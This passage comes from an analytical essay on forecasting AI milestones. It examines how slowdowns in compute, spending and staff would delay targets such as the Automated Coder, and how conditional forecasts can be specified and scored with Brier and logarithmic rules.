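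If a tenfold drop in experiment compute makes algorithmic progress 2.5 times slower, the formula gives a 3.7-fold slowdown when β is 0.4 and a fivefold slowdown when β is 1. If the drop makes algorithmic progress five times slower, which is plausible once AI labour is abundant and experiments are scarce, the formula gives a sevenfold slowdown when β is 1. These values cover most of the 80% interval.

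In the full simulations, the main source of uncertainty was how fast algorithms are improving now, though the effect of experiment compute on research effort also mattered. The timing of a cut mattered much less than the timing of a stop in growth. A cut two years before the Automated Coder slowed progress about fivefold, and a later cut slowed it about sixfold.

Even the modified model probably understates the effect of a cut, because it treats AI development as one continuous training run that a company can always add to. Some advances may require training a new model from scratch, which would take far longer with a tenth of the chips.

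### Separating the condition from the model

The estimates of delay range from one year to nine, and the tenfold cut has no single delay at all.

| Estimate | Condition | Main assumptions | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand calculation | Compute growth halves after two years | Time horizon grows in proportion to compute | 3.8 years for a milestone ten doublings away |
| Whitfill and colleagues | Growth slows from about 2028, following OpenAI's plans | As above, with no help from AI labour | 2 to 7 years, depending on the milestone |
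| AI Futures Model | Growth stops at the start of 2027 | Human labour grows and AI helps with research | About 9 years for the Automated Coder |
| AI Futures Model | Growth stops at the start of 2029 | As above | About 1 year for the Automated Coder |
| Modified AI Futures Model | Compute falls tenfold, then stays fixed | New algorithms improve only new training | Progress about 6 times slower than with frozen inputs |

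Both runs use the same model and settings, so the gap between nine years and one year comes entirely from the condition. In Whitfill and colleagues' results, the gap between two and seven years comes from the choice of milestone, and neither gap reflects a disagreement about how AI research works.

To find where the two models really disagree, a forecaster has to apply the same condition to both, such as a halving of compute growth. On the rough figures behind the AI Futures Model, this halves the contribution of training compute and eventually slows algorithmic progress to 65% of its usual pace, since 70% of the growth in research effort comes from experiment compute. Overall progress falls to about 58% of its usual pace, compared with 50% in the model of Whitfill and colleagues. Using 58% instead of 50% in the hand calculation would bring the milestone forward from 9.7 years to about 8.7,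 a modest difference given how little the two models have in common.

The two models differ much more if compute stops growing entirely. In the formula of Whitfill and colleagues, the time horizon then stops growing too, although the research equation behind it would still allow small improvements at a declining rate. In the AI Futures Model, growing labour keeps progress going at about 15% of its usual pace in the long run, not counting any help from AI. A milestone that had been a few years away would arrive very late in the AI Futures Model and might not arrive for generations in the Whitfill model.

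The choice of model has little effect on forecast dates if investment only slows, but a large effect if the supply of chips stops growing. In a mild slowdown, forecasters would learn more from working out when it starts and how far away the milestone is. If the supply stopped growing, they would need to know how much researchers can achieve with a fixed stock of chips, which no leading AI company has yet had to find out.

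## Will money, chips and researchers keep growing?

To predict when a milestone will be reached, a forecaster has to judge how likely a slowdown is, when it would begin and how much delay it would cause. In late 2026 the main research inputs were still growing quickly, though at very different rates.

The compute figures in the table come from Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* and *Data Insights*. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) adds up the capital spending of Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta, which are leading the construction of data centres. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) gives OpenAI's revenue, and *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (Epoch AI, 2026) gives Anthropic's. Both revenue figures are annualised, meaning they extend recent revenue over a full year.

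| Input | Growth | Date | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power of AI chips sold each quarter | 2.5-fold a year since 2024, after about 6-fold in 2023 | November 2026 | Epoch AI |
| Training compute of the largest language models | 5-fold a year since 2020 | November 2026 | Epoch AI |
| Anthropic's spending on compute | 4-fold a year, to nearly $10 billion in the third quarter | November 2026 | Epoch AI |
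| OpenAI's spending on compute | 3-fold a year | November 2026 | Epoch AI |
| Capital spending by the four companies | Up 84% in a year, to over $210 billion in the third quarter | October 2026 | Fitzgerald |
| OpenAI's revenue | From $13 billion to over $40 billion in a year | August 2026 | You and Bye |
| Anthropic's revenue | From $9 billion to about $45 billion in five months | May 2026 | Epoch AI |
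| Staff at leading AI companies | 2- to 3-fold a year | 2023–2025 | Cunningham and colleagues |

The staff figures are old and uncertain. OpenAI's staff grew about 1.7-fold a year and Anthropic's threefold, according to counts based on press reports, but market research firms put OpenAI's staff at about twice the press figures.

The big cloud companies have been raising their capital spending by about 70% a year, and each dollar spent on AI chips buys about 49% more computing power than it did a year earlier. Multiplying 1.7 by 1.49 gives the 2.5-fold annual growth in the total computing power of chips sold. OpenAI's total compute has grown faster, about fourfold a year, because the company has taken a rising share of the world's chips. Training compute has grown faster still, partly because companies train each model for longer.

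### When there are no more chips to take

AI companies can't increase their share of the world's compute indefinitely. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic and OpenAI used 15–20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. If their compute grew enough faster than the world's to raise their combined share by 33% a year, that share would go from 20% to 40% in two and a half years and about 80% in five. It would have to stop rising sooner if Google, Meta and xAI were expanding at the same pace.

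After that, the leading companies' compute could grow only as fast as the world's. Epoch AI expects AI capital spending of perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. The next table shows how much the world would have to spend in 2030 for chip sales to grow at various rates, if a dollar continues to buy 49% more computing power each year.

| Yearly growth in computing power sold | Yearly growth in spending | Spending in 2030 |
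|---|---|---|
| 4-fold | 2.7-fold | $19 trillion |
| 3-fold | 2.0-fold | $8.2 trillion |
| 2.5-fold | 1.7-fold | $4.7 trillion |
| 2-fold | 1.3-fold | $2.4 trillion |
| 1.49-fold | None | $1 trillion |

Fourfold growth would take nearly a fifth of today's world output, about the share that GATE's imaginary planner invests. Epoch AI thinks this growth would be feasible only if AI were already dramatically speeding up the economy's growth.

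The AI Futures Project's schedule assumes that AGI has not arrived by 2030. By then, growth in experiment compute slows to twofold a year and growth in human staff to 1.5-fold. If the whole industry's chip purchases grew at even this slower twofold rate, spending would have to rise well above $2 trillion by 2030.

Compute would keep growing even if spending didn't, because old chips would still be running and new ones would be better. After several years of 2.5-fold growth in sales, a year of flat spending would raise the world's stock of computing power about 1.9-fold, ignoring chips that wear out. If spending stayed flat, growth would then gradually slow towards 1.5-fold a year. Epoch AI therefore expects growth to slow around 2029 rather than stop.

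### Lead times

Larger projects also take longer to build. Epoch AI has estimated that each tenfold increase in a company's compute adds about a year to its lead time, the time between planning a project and using the result.

| Investment in compute | What it requires | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Less than $30 million | Renting chips | Almost none |
| $30 million to $1 billion | Buying chips | About 6 months |
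| $3 billion | Building a data centre | 1–2 years |
| $10–30 billion | Building a very large data centre or power plant | 2–3 years |
| $30 billion | Upgrading a chip factory | 2 years |
| $300 billion | Building an advanced chip factory | 4–5 years |

When Epoch AI made the estimate, OpenAI had about $15 billion worth of compute, and its spending was growing 2.2-fold a year. At that rate, it would have a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030. Longer lead times pushed the date back to about 2035.

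Going from $15 billion to $1 trillion takes less than two tenfold increases, but the delays add up to five years because investors pay for one expansion, wait to see what it earns, and only then pay for the next. Suppose each expansion multiplies compute by 2.2 and would once have taken a year. Each now takes about four months longer than the one before, so five of them take about ten years instead of five. Epoch AI also mentions a lead time that grows by eight months, or possibly only four, for each tenfold increase, in which case the five expansions would take about 8.4 or 6.7 years.

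So far, companies have not waited. OpenAI's president testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, triple its 2025 spending. By the end of September, Google had committed to $924 billion of future purchases, according to its statement in Fitzgerald. Construction has also sped up. In its lead-time article, Epoch AI gave late 2029 or 2030 as the expected date for Meta's Hyperion data centre. It now expects Hyperion to have the computing power of 3.7 million H100s (an Nvidia chip used as a common unit) by January 2028, more than twice the capacity of the largest site known today.

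Data centres still face physical delays. A gigawatt data centre takes about two years to build, and Microsoft cut its planned spending for 2026 by $5 billion because outside suppliers were late in delivering capacity. But the argument for a slowdown depends on investors waiting to see returns before they commit more money, and until at least the autumn of 2026 they were willing to commit it beforehand.

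### Does revenue growth have to slow?

Companies can keep making larger commitments only if somebody eventually earns the money back. In *The case for multi-decade AI timelines*, Erdil (2025) argues that revenue growth usually slows as an industry gets bigger. Internet companies' combined revenue rose from under $1 billion in 1990 to $800 billion in 2000, doubling about once a year. Since then, it has doubled at most twice after adjusting for inflation.

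Erdil estimated that AI able to do all remote work would bring in about $20 trillion a year, based on what people now earn from such work. If Nvidia's revenue kept growing at a constant percentage rate, it would reach that figure in seven to eight years. But since early 2023 Nvidia had been adding about $20 billion of annualised revenue each quarter, and at that linear pace it would take centuries. Erdil chose a path in between, with the growth rate falling by about 30% with every doubling. If the first doubling takes a year, the fifth takes more than four, and all five take about eleven and a half years instead of the five they would take at a constant growth rate.

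Erdil acknowledges that the 30% is a judgement, and AI companies' revenue has not followed that path since. In early 2026 Epoch AI warned that growth as fast as Anthropic's often slows, and that Anthropic's might already have slowed from tenfold a year to sevenfold. Both Anthropic and OpenAI expected to grow more slowly in 2026 than their past trends implied. But Anthropic's annualised revenue then more than tripled in three months.

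By May 2026, better models were apparently bringing in more revenue per chip, so another of Erdil's observations looks out of date. Erdil observed that in 2025 the AI industry was earning roughly $10,000 a year for each H100's worth of computing power, no more than when ChatGPT came out, so its revenue had grown only because it was running more chips. But between the end of 2025 and May 2026, Anthropic's revenue rose about fivefold while its compute probably no more than doubled.

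None of this refutes the comparison with the internet, whose revenue doubled every year for a decade before it slowed. If AI revenue of $100 billion tripled every year, it would pass $8 trillion in four years. Growth has to slow at some point unless AI makes the whole economy grow much faster. Erdil's case is more convincing for the 2030s than for 2027.

### The financing strain of autumn 2026

Until recently the cloud companies could pay for data centres out of their own earnings. According to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, the five largest were on course to spend more on capital projects in the third quarter of 2026 than their operations brought in. Fitzgerald found that Amazon, Google and Meta each spent more than their operations brought in. Companies have to cover such a gap by using savings, borrowing or selling shares.

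Fitzgerald's four companies had $62 billion left after capital spending over the past twelve months, 70% less than a year earlier. *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* (Chittum, 2026) reports that Amazon went from a surplus of $14.8 billion to a deficit of $42.4 billion. Amazon's shares fell about 7% after its October results. Shares in Alphabet, Google's parent company, fell almost 13% in their worst day ever, even though its cloud revenue had more than doubled. Investors worried about slower growth in its search business as well as its spending on AI.

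However, the companies raised their combined spending plans for 2026 from about $640 billion in January to $720–740 billion in October, and they expect to spend more in 2027. Microsoft still had more demand than it could meet. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) concluded from Anthropic's expansion that money was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle to compute growth, though it reached this conclusion in August, before the worst of the strain.

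Local opposition has also stopped some projects. Cunningham and colleagues cite a count of at least 20 American data centres cancelled in the first three months of 2026, and $85 billion worth cancelled over three years. By comparison, the four companies spent six times that $85 billion in the first nine months of 2026.

Long construction times make the next two years easier to predict. Companies have already ordered much of the computing power that will arrive in 2027 and 2028, so a financing crisis now would mostly reduce what arrives later. Without a deliberate slowdown or government limits on compute, growth will probably stay close to recent rates until about 2028. Slower growth becomes much more likely by 2030.

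### Higher revenue and AI workers

Recent revenue is the best evidence that growth could continue for longer. OpenAI and Anthropic once projected a combined $85 billion in revenue by 2027, which The Information described as optimistic. They passed that annual rate by July 2026. Lipschultz and Metz (2026) report in *Anthropic revenue surges to over $11.5 billion in second quarter* that Anthropic alone took in more than $11.5 billion that quarter.

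Higher sales don't necessarily leave a company with more money to spend on chips, though. Anthropic reported its first profit that quarter, but OpenAI's loss grew faster than its revenue, according to TNW's *Anthropic’s revenue passed OpenAI’s for the first time last quarter*. OpenAI also cut the prices of two new models after business customers moved some of their work to cheaper Chinese ones. When competition is strong, better models may benefit customers more than the companies that have to pay for new data centres.

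Research labour could also grow faster than the number of people. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that, by mid-August, AI agents in the company's research organisation were running for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every human workday. Before June, the agents had run for fewer total hours than the humans worked. An agent's workday is usually worth less than a person's. A researcher had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, and the agents did very little high-level planning.

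The median researcher was using more than $600 worth of AI a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers. Epoch AI found that researchers' use of coding agents, valued at those prices, had recently been doubling about every month. At that rate, the median would reach about $2.5 million a day in a year, so this growth has to slow soon.

In the longer run, the number of AI workers depends on chips and on how efficiently models run. Epoch AI estimates that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, compared with 2.6-fold for computing power. Even the lower rate is above the 1.5-fold growth in human staff that the AI Futures Project expects by 2030, so an input path that counts only people could leave out most of the growth in labour. A path that also counts AI workers would still need a condition on compute. OpenAI reports that compute already limits its research and may limit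 it more as other bottlenecks disappear.

### Progress pays for its own inputs

So far this section has treated the inputs as if they were separate from AI progress, but better models earn much of the money that buys more compute and data. Cunningham and colleagues call this an economic feedback loop, and they give a condition for the combined loops to accelerate without outside help:

research loop + money spent on training compute and data + money spent on experiments and AI workers > 1

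Each term is roughly the further percentage gain in capability that a 1% gain produces by that route. In the research loop, AI improves algorithms directly, with compute fixed. Spending on training compute or data makes the next model more capable even if algorithms don't improve, while spending on experiments and AI workers improves the algorithms.

Cunningham and colleagues have not estimated this version of the condition, but we can roughly estimate the middle term. By their numbers, tripling training compute raises a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index by about seven points. The AI Futures Project found that revenue had grown tenfold for every 15 points, so a seven-point gain would correspond to almost triple the revenue. If a company spent a constant share of its revenue on training compute, it could then almost triple its compute again. The middle term is therefore about 1,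 and buying chips would come close to sustaining the acceleration even without automated research.

That is probably too high. Revenue also rose because AI companies hired salespeople and customers had time to adopt the products, neither of which required a better model. A single company can also grow by taking business from others, which the world economy can't do. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives in which nine out of ten saw no effect of AI on their firm's productivity or employment over three years. Investment could also, in their phrase, "run out of GDP", because AI spending depends more on growth in total output as it takes up more of the economy.

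Even a weaker loop is a problem for forecasts that fix their inputs in advance. Suppose a forecast assumes that, from 2027, compute doubles and algorithmic efficiency triples each year. Effective compute then grows sixfold a year, which adds nearly 12 points a year to the index. If OpenAI and Anthropic's combined revenue kept its past relationship with the index, it would also grow about sixfold a year, from $100 billion to about $22 trillion in three years. Their compute spending, now about $90 billion a year, would only need to rise to about $220 billion, or 1% of that revenue, because compute prices are falling.

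Companies earning that much would buy far more chips if they could get them, or they might never earn that much because they would need more chips to serve so many customers. In either case, the assumed inputs are inconsistent with the capability forecast.

A forecast that assumes fast growth can be just as inconsistent. A forecaster might assume that compute grows fourfold a year until 2030 and still give a 30% chance that AI can't do most remote work by then. In those cases, investors would have to put trillions of dollars a year into a technology that had not yet transformed the economy. They would probably stop well before 2030, so compute would not grow as assumed.

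The AI Futures Project avoids part of the problem by applying its slower schedules only if AGI has not arrived. But AI systems just short of AGI would also bring in enormous revenue, and the project's model doesn't account for spending that revenue on more chips.

Assuming a fixed path for inputs is much safer over one or two years than over ten, because customers take time to adopt a better model and companies take time to build data centres. Investors can shorten the delay by paying for chips before the revenue arrives, and they still provide most of the money AI companies spend, according to Cunningham and colleagues. Inputs could therefore fall if investors lose confidence, even while the models continue to improve.

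### Why the yearly chance falls after 2030

If growth in inputs has to slow around 2030, a milestone becomes less likely to arrive in any given year after that. Suppose a forecaster thinks a milestone needs somewhere between today's effective compute and ten billion times as much. The forecaster gives each of the ten tenfold increases in that range a 10% chance of being the one that reaches the milestone.

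| Years | Yearly growth in effective compute | Chance of arrival each year | Total chance by the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027–2030 | 10-fold | 10% | 40% |
| 2031–2034 | 4-fold | 6% | 64% |
| 2035–2040 | 2-fold | 3% | 82% |

Without the slowdown, the total would reach 50% at the end of 2031 and 80% at the end of 2034. The slowdown delays the 50% date by about eight months and the 80% date by more than five years.

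The Automated Coder forecasts in the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* have a similar shape. Lifland's probability rises by about 15 percentage points a year between June 2027 and January 2030, then by about one point a year until 2070. Halstead's rises by about 20 points a year until January 2029, then by about two points a year until 2050. Kokotajlo gives a 90% chance by April 2030, so a later slowdown would affect only the remaining 10%.

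Slower growth in inputs only partly explains these long tails. If the Automated Coder has not arrived by 2030, that will also be evidence that it is harder to build than the forecasters thought, and some of the remaining obstacles might take decades however much is spent.

Disappointing progress would also reduce the inputs. If AI companies still need most of their human programmers in 2030, they will probably be earning less than investors hoped, and investment is likely to slow by more than the average of all possible paths implies. If the Automated Coder arrives in 2028, its revenue may keep compute growing quickly into the 2030s, but the extra compute can't affect an arrival that has already happened. A forecaster who uses the average path for every case will therefore overestimate the yearly chance of the Automated Coder arriving in the 2030s.

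## How should the conditions be written and scored?

If the milestone in a conditional forecast isn't reached by the predicted date, the forecaster can say that compute grew too slowly or that companies hired too few people, and critics may have no way to show otherwise. The fusion planners of 1976 could fairly blame their budget because they had published the amount they needed for every year, but few AI forecasters have specified their conditions as exactly.

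The AI Futures Project's current forecasts have this problem. They apply only if AI development goes "as fast as is technically feasible", and *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* gives no test for whether it has. Kokotajlo gives the Automated Coder a 90% chance of arriving by April 2030. If it hasn't arrived by then, some company will probably have delayed a model for safety tests, and some town will probably have blocked a data centre. Critics and defenders of the forecast could then sincerely disagree about whether such delays mean the condition wasn't met.

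Vague outcomes leave similar room for argument. When the team regraded the AI 2027 scenario in August, its biggest miss was a prediction about how prominent AI would be in a public survey. The survey showed no change, but AI seemed much more prominent than a year earlier, so the team wondered whether it had picked the wrong measure, though it still counted the miss. It may have picked the wrong one, but a forecaster who can change measures after seeing the result can explain away almost any miss.

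### Settling the terms in advance

Forecasters can remove most of the excuse that their assumptions didn't hold by publishing a measurable condition, the data source that will show whether it was met, a probability for each input path, and the average across the paths.

The measurable condition and the named source prevent arguments about whether inputs fell short. Because each path has a probability, a forecaster who gave fast compute growth a 90% chance and then blames slow growth for a missed date is admitting to a bad forecast of compute. The average across paths can be checked whatever the inputs turn out to be.

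Under these rules, a single result cannot refute a forecast. A milestone with a 60% chance of arriving will fail to arrive four times in ten, so judging a forecaster takes many forecasts. A forecaster could also say that the condition measured the wrong thing. For example, chip sales might have grown on schedule while companies used the chips to serve customers instead of doing research. That explanation might be true and worth knowing, but the forecast should still count as a miss because the forecaster chose the measure.

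### An invented example

The forecast below follows these rules. All its probabilities are invented. It borrows the definition of AGI from the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 survey.

| Term | Wording |
|---|---|
| Milestone | AGI exists before 1 January 2033 |
| Judge | A majority of a panel whose members the forecaster names in advance |
| Condition | Average yearly growth in the computing power of AI chips sold, from the fourth quarter of 2026 to the fourth quarter of 2029 |
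| Data source | Epoch AI's estimates as they stand on 30 June 2030, ignoring later revisions |
| Substitute source | Chipmakers' revenue multiplied by computing power per dollar, if Epoch AI stops publishing |
| Early arrival | If AGI arrives before the end of 2029, growth counts only up to the previous quarter |

| Input path | Yearly growth in chip sales | Chance of this path | Chance of AGI on this path | Contribution to the average |
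|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | Above 2.2-fold | 50% | 60% | 30% |
| Slower | 1.5- to 2.2-fold | 35% | 40% | 14% |
| Stalled | Below 1.5-fold | 15% | 20% | 3% |
| Average | | | | 47% |

The fast path includes the recent pace of growth, and "stalled" means spending on chips has stopped rising. Within each path, the forecaster has averaged over everything else, including hiring, regulation and war.

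The condition stops three years before the milestone's deadline so that AGI arriving in those three years can't affect whether it is met. If the condition ran to the end of 2032, an AGI that arrived in 2031 could set off a rush to buy chips, which might put the world on the fast path after the fact. The fast path would then appear to raise the chance of AGI more than it did. The rule about early arrival deals with the same problem before 2030.

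Any boundary between paths is a little arbitrary. Growth of 2.19-fold and 2.21-fold would fall on different paths even though the difference hardly matters. A forecaster could add more paths, but each would then be less likely to happen, and so less likely to be tested.

### Scoring what happened and ignoring what didn't

The Brier score is the squared difference between a probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better, and a forecaster who always says 50% gets 0.25.

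Suppose chip sales grow 1.8-fold a year and AGI has not arrived by 2033. The conditional forecast for that growth rate was 40%, which scores (0.40 − 0)² = 0.16. The average of 47% scores 0.47² = 0.22. The forecasts of 60% and 20% are void because their conditions were not met.

Conditional prediction markets work in the same way. Traders buy contracts that pay out if an event happens, and they get their money back if the condition fails, as the blogger Dynomight explains in *Futarchy's fundamental flaw*. Forecasts about unlikely conditions are therefore rarely tested. The forecaster puts the chance that anyone will check the 20% figure for a stall at only 15%, so the average penalty for a careless answer is 15% of what it would be if the test were certain. No one can rerun the years from 2026 to 2032 to test the other paths.

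One remedy is to score the forecast of the inputs and the outcome together. The example implies six probabilities, one for each combination of path and outcome. The table compares them with those of a second forecaster, who gives the same chance of AGI on each path but thinks the fast path is 90% likely and the others 5% each.

| What happens | Original forecaster | Overconfident forecaster |
|---|---|---|
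| Fast growth, AGI | 30% | 54% |
| Fast growth, no AGI | 20% | 36% |
| Slower growth, AGI | 14% | 2% |
| Slower growth, no AGI | 21% | 3% |
| Stalled growth, AGI | 3% | 1% |
| Stalled growth, no AGI | 12% | 4% |

If growth is slower and there is no AGI, each forecaster's joint Brier score is the sum of six squared differences. For the original forecaster, it is

0.30² + 0.20² + 0.14² + (0.21 − 1)² + 0.03² + 0.12² = 0.79

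The overconfident forecaster scores 1.36 on a scale from 0 to 2, where lower is better. Giving all six combinations equal chances would have scored 0.83. On the conditional forecast alone, the two forecasters would have tied at 0.16, because both said 40%. The joint score penalises the overconfident forecaster for expecting too much compute, a mistake that the excuse about inputs would have hidden.

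A logarithmic score separates the mistakes. It is the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened, and higher is better. For the original forecaster,

ln 0.21 = ln 0.35 + ln 0.60 = −1.05 − 0.51

and for the overconfident one, ln 0.03 = ln 0.05 + ln 0.60 = −3.00 − 0.51. The term for the input path is much worse, while the term for AGI is the same. These are the input error and the conversion error again, this time for a forecaster who has no model to rerun.

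*Futarchy would be better with combinatorial markets* (2025) proposes the equivalent change for prediction markets, in which one market on every combination of decision and outcome replaces the bets that organisers would otherwise call off. But no scoring rule, including joint scoring, can show whether 60% was a good forecast for a fast path that never happened.

### Dropping the date, or rerunning the model

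Forecasters can also avoid void forecasts by tying them to a level of effective compute instead of a date. Someone might give AGI a 50% chance of arriving by the time the best model has 10,000 times today's effective compute. Slower growth in compute would then postpone the test instead of cancelling it. If effective compute grew tenfold a year, the test would come after four years. If it only doubled each year, the test would come after about thirteen.

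Effective compute is hard to measure. For a pilot survey of eight experts on AI forecasting and ten superforecasters, METR and the Forecasting Research Institute defined the increase between two models as the factor by which a team using the older model's algorithms would have had to raise its compute to match the newer model, with about three months to adapt. No single benchmark can compare models that are very far apart, so the survey relied on an imaginary panel of experts who would judge the models' relative economic value. Some participants still seem to have understood the terms differently. A forecast in effective compute would need a real panel, and a reader who wants a date would still have to predict how fast effective compute will grow.

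Forecasters who have a model can rerun it with the actual inputs, as Crox did with Davidson's. This tests the forecast on whatever path the world took, including paths nobody listed. It works only if the forecaster saves a copy of the model when making the forecast. The AI Futures Project keeps improving its model. In August it removed an assumption that AI was not yet speeding up research, which had made the model predict the Automated Coder too early. The correction was sensible, but rerunning the corrected model would not test the original forecast.

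Forecasters also adjust their models' results by hand. Halstead's version gave the Automated Coder a 70% chance of arriving by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035. Halstead thought this was overconfident and published 60% and 80% instead, according to *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. A fair rerun would need a rule, written beforehand, for adjusting the new result in the same way.

Joint scoring is the best default because it needs neither a model nor an agreed measure of effective compute. A rerun is a useful addition because it can test a forecast against the exact path of inputs, whereas the joint score has only three broad bands.

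### When compute slows because AI disappointed

The forecast in the invented example doesn't show that stalling chip sales would cut the chance of AGI by the end of 2032 from 60% to 20%, though a government official might read it that way. Chip sales might stall because AI had disappointed investors, and in that case AGI was probably further away to begin with.

Dynomight uses the standard notation, in which P(A | B) is the probability of A when someone observes B, and P(A | do(B)) is the probability of A when someone brings B about. For example, people with high vitamin D levels are about 56% as likely to die in a given year as people with low levels. But they also tend to be richer, thinner and less likely to smoke, and randomised trials suggest that taking vitamin D lowers the risk of death slightly at most.

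To show how large the difference could be for AI, again with invented numbers, suppose there is a 60% chance that AGI is fairly easy to build and a 40% chance that it is hard.

| | AGI is easy | AGI is hard |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that chip sales stall | 5% | 30% |
| Chance of AGI by the end of 2032 if they stall | 50% | 12.5% |
| Chance of AGI by the end of 2032 if they don't | 70% | 15% |

The probability that AGI is easy and a stall happens is 0.6 × 0.05 = 0.03, and the probability that AGI is hard and a stall happens is 0.4 × 0.30 = 0.12. If there is a stall, the probability that AGI is hard is therefore 0.12 / 0.15 = 80%. The chance of AGI is then 0.2 × 50% + 0.8 × 12.5% = 20%, the figure in the example. If there is no stall, the same method gives 52%.

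Suppose a government imposes the stall for reasons unrelated to AI's progress. The stall is then not evidence that AGI is hard, so the chance of AGI is 0.6 × 50% + 0.4 × 12.5% = 35%. If the government instead made sure that sales kept growing, the chance would be 0.6 × 70% + 0.4 × 15% = 48%. Stalling chip sales therefore lowers the chance by 13 percentage points, while the observed forecasts differ by 32. The official would have overestimated the policy's effect by a factor of about two and a half.

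The error can also go the other way. In another of Dynomight's examples, if President Trump decided to enforce a no-fly zone over Ukraine, the forecast risk of nuclear war would rise partly because the decision would reveal a mood that might lead him to take other risks. Similarly, a government is most likely to cap compute when AI looks alarmingly capable, so news of a cap could raise a forecaster's probability of AGI even though the cap itself made AGI less likely.

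Sometimes another event causes both the condition and the outcome. *Prediction Markets are Confounded*, a 2015 post by Anders_H, describes a hypothetical market on whether the United States would suffer a nuclear attack if Hillary Clinton became president. Both the election and the attack depended on whether Kim Jong-un still led North Korea, so the market price could not show how electing Clinton would affect the risk of an attack. A war over Taiwan could confound an AI forecast in the same way, because it would cut the supply of chips and also disrupt research in other ways.

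Forecasters treat conditions as evidence. In METR's pilot survey, the superforecasters' median chance of a threefold acceleration in effective compute by 2029 rose from 8% to 18% when they assumed that AI had outperformed human researchers on month-long open-ended projects. The experts' median hardly moved, from 20% to 20.5%. When the survey made the acceleration itself a condition, experts generally took it to mean that AGI had arrived, while superforecasters were divided, so the two groups were answering the same question about somewhat different scenarios.

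### Can markets avoid the problem?

Refunds for failed conditions can create a further bias. Dynomight imagined two coins. Coin A lands heads 60% of the time. Coin B has a 59% chance of always landing heads and otherwise always lands tails. The organisers will flip whichever coin has the higher market price and refund all bets on the other. If traders expect to learn what coin B is before the market closes, they should pay more for it, because they will probably get a refund if it always lands tails. When Bolton Bailey tried this with real traders, the price of coin B rose far above that of coin A, although coin A was more likely to land heads.

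In *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, Hanson accepts that the prices in such cases are badly biased, but attributes the bias to new information that arrives after traders set a price and before somebody makes the decision. Hanson would let people with inside information trade, and would have decision-makers announce the timing just before they decide. Making some decisions at random would also work. If a decision might come at any time, the organisers could open a new market before each possible date, with waiting as one of the options.

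These remedies might suit a cap on compute that a government votes on, although no government will cap the world's chip supply at random to improve forecasts. They don't suit a slowdown that nobody decides on, such as investors losing interest over three years of disappointing models.

A forecaster can at least state the cause in the condition. "Growth falls below 1.5-fold a year because of a government cap announced before July 2027" is much more useful for judging a cap than "growth falls below 1.5-fold a year", although the cap could still be a sign of how advanced AI is. Models can estimate the effect of an imposed slowdown more directly. When the AI Futures Model stops compute growth in 2027, the stop applies to every simulation, whether AI has been progressing quickly or slowly. The resulting delay of about nine years is therefore an estimate of what an imposed stop would do, but that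 estimate is very hard to score unless someone imposes a stop.

### Too many conditions

Adding causes and clauses makes a forecast clearer but less likely to be tested, because every condition must hold. Five independent conditions that are each 70% likely will all hold only about 17% of the time.

A long list of conditions can also distort the overall probability. In *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) broke their milestone into ten steps. They defined transformative AGI as, roughly, AI that can do nearly all valuable tasks, including physical ones, at human cost or less. They estimated the probability of each step assuming the earlier ones had succeeded, then multiplied these probabilities. The last column of the table halves each step's chance of failure.

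| Step by 2043 | Their estimate | With half the chance of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers invent the algorithms | 60% | 80% |
| AI learns faster than people do | 40% | 70% |
| Running it costs less than $25 an hour | 16% | 58% |
| Companies mass-produce cheap, good robots | 60% | 80% |
| Production of chips and power grows massively | 46% | 73% |
| Regulation does not derail it | 70% | 85% |
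| Harm or delay caused by AI does not derail it | 90% | 95% |
| War does not derail it | 70% | 85% |
| Pandemics do not derail it | 90% | 95% |
| Depressions do not derail it | 95% | 97.5% |
| All ten | 0.4% | 12% |

Multiplying the probabilities is correct if every step is necessary and each probability assumes that the earlier steps have happened. But small errors in the same direction compound quickly. If Allyn-Feuer and Sanders had given each step half its true probability, the true answer would be about thirty times theirs. The five technical steps alone multiply to 1.1%, so the wars, pandemics and other disruptions matter less than they seem to.

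A commenter on the forum version, *Transformative AGI by 2043 is less than 1% likely*, objected that the forecast required too many separate successes. The commenter compared it to estimating the chance that the sum of five normally distributed numbers will be above its average. That chance is 1 in 2, but a forecaster who required each number to be above its own average would estimate 1 in 32.

Forecasters can easily make the same mistake with research inputs. Suppose a milestone needs 1,000 times today's effective compute, and a forecaster expects a tenfold gain each from spending, cheaper computation and better algorithms. If each has an independent 50% chance of reaching tenfold, the chance that all three do is 12.5%. But the milestone doesn't require that. A 30-fold gain from algorithms would make up for a spending gain of only fourfold, provided computation still gets ten times cheaper.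 If each gain is as likely to beat tenfold by a given factor as to miss it by that factor, the chance of reaching 1,000 is 50%.

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders replied that they had not multiplied unconditional probabilities. They assumed, for example, that a world on course for AGI would build chip factories and power stations far faster than they otherwise expected, and would also face higher risks of war and regulation. This answers the charge that they treated the steps as independent, but it doesn't show that all ten steps are necessary, or that a very good result on one can't make up for a poor result on another. The commenter conceded that the paper allows for software much better than the brain when it estimates running costs, so the 16% already includes some of that compensation.

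Dependence on timing is harder to capture in a list of successes. The reply acknowledged that learning speed would be no obstacle if researchers already had AGI, but a serious one if they invented it in 2038 and had only a few years left to train it for nearly every job. The 40% therefore depends on when the algorithms arrive as well as whether they do. Forecasting when each step will happen would handle this better than forecasting whether it will happen by 2043.

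One or two conditions are usually enough for a forecast based on research inputs. The best candidates are inputs that could plausibly take very different paths, would change the predicted date a lot, and can be measured. The forecaster can average over the other inputs.

### Which inputs can outsiders measure?

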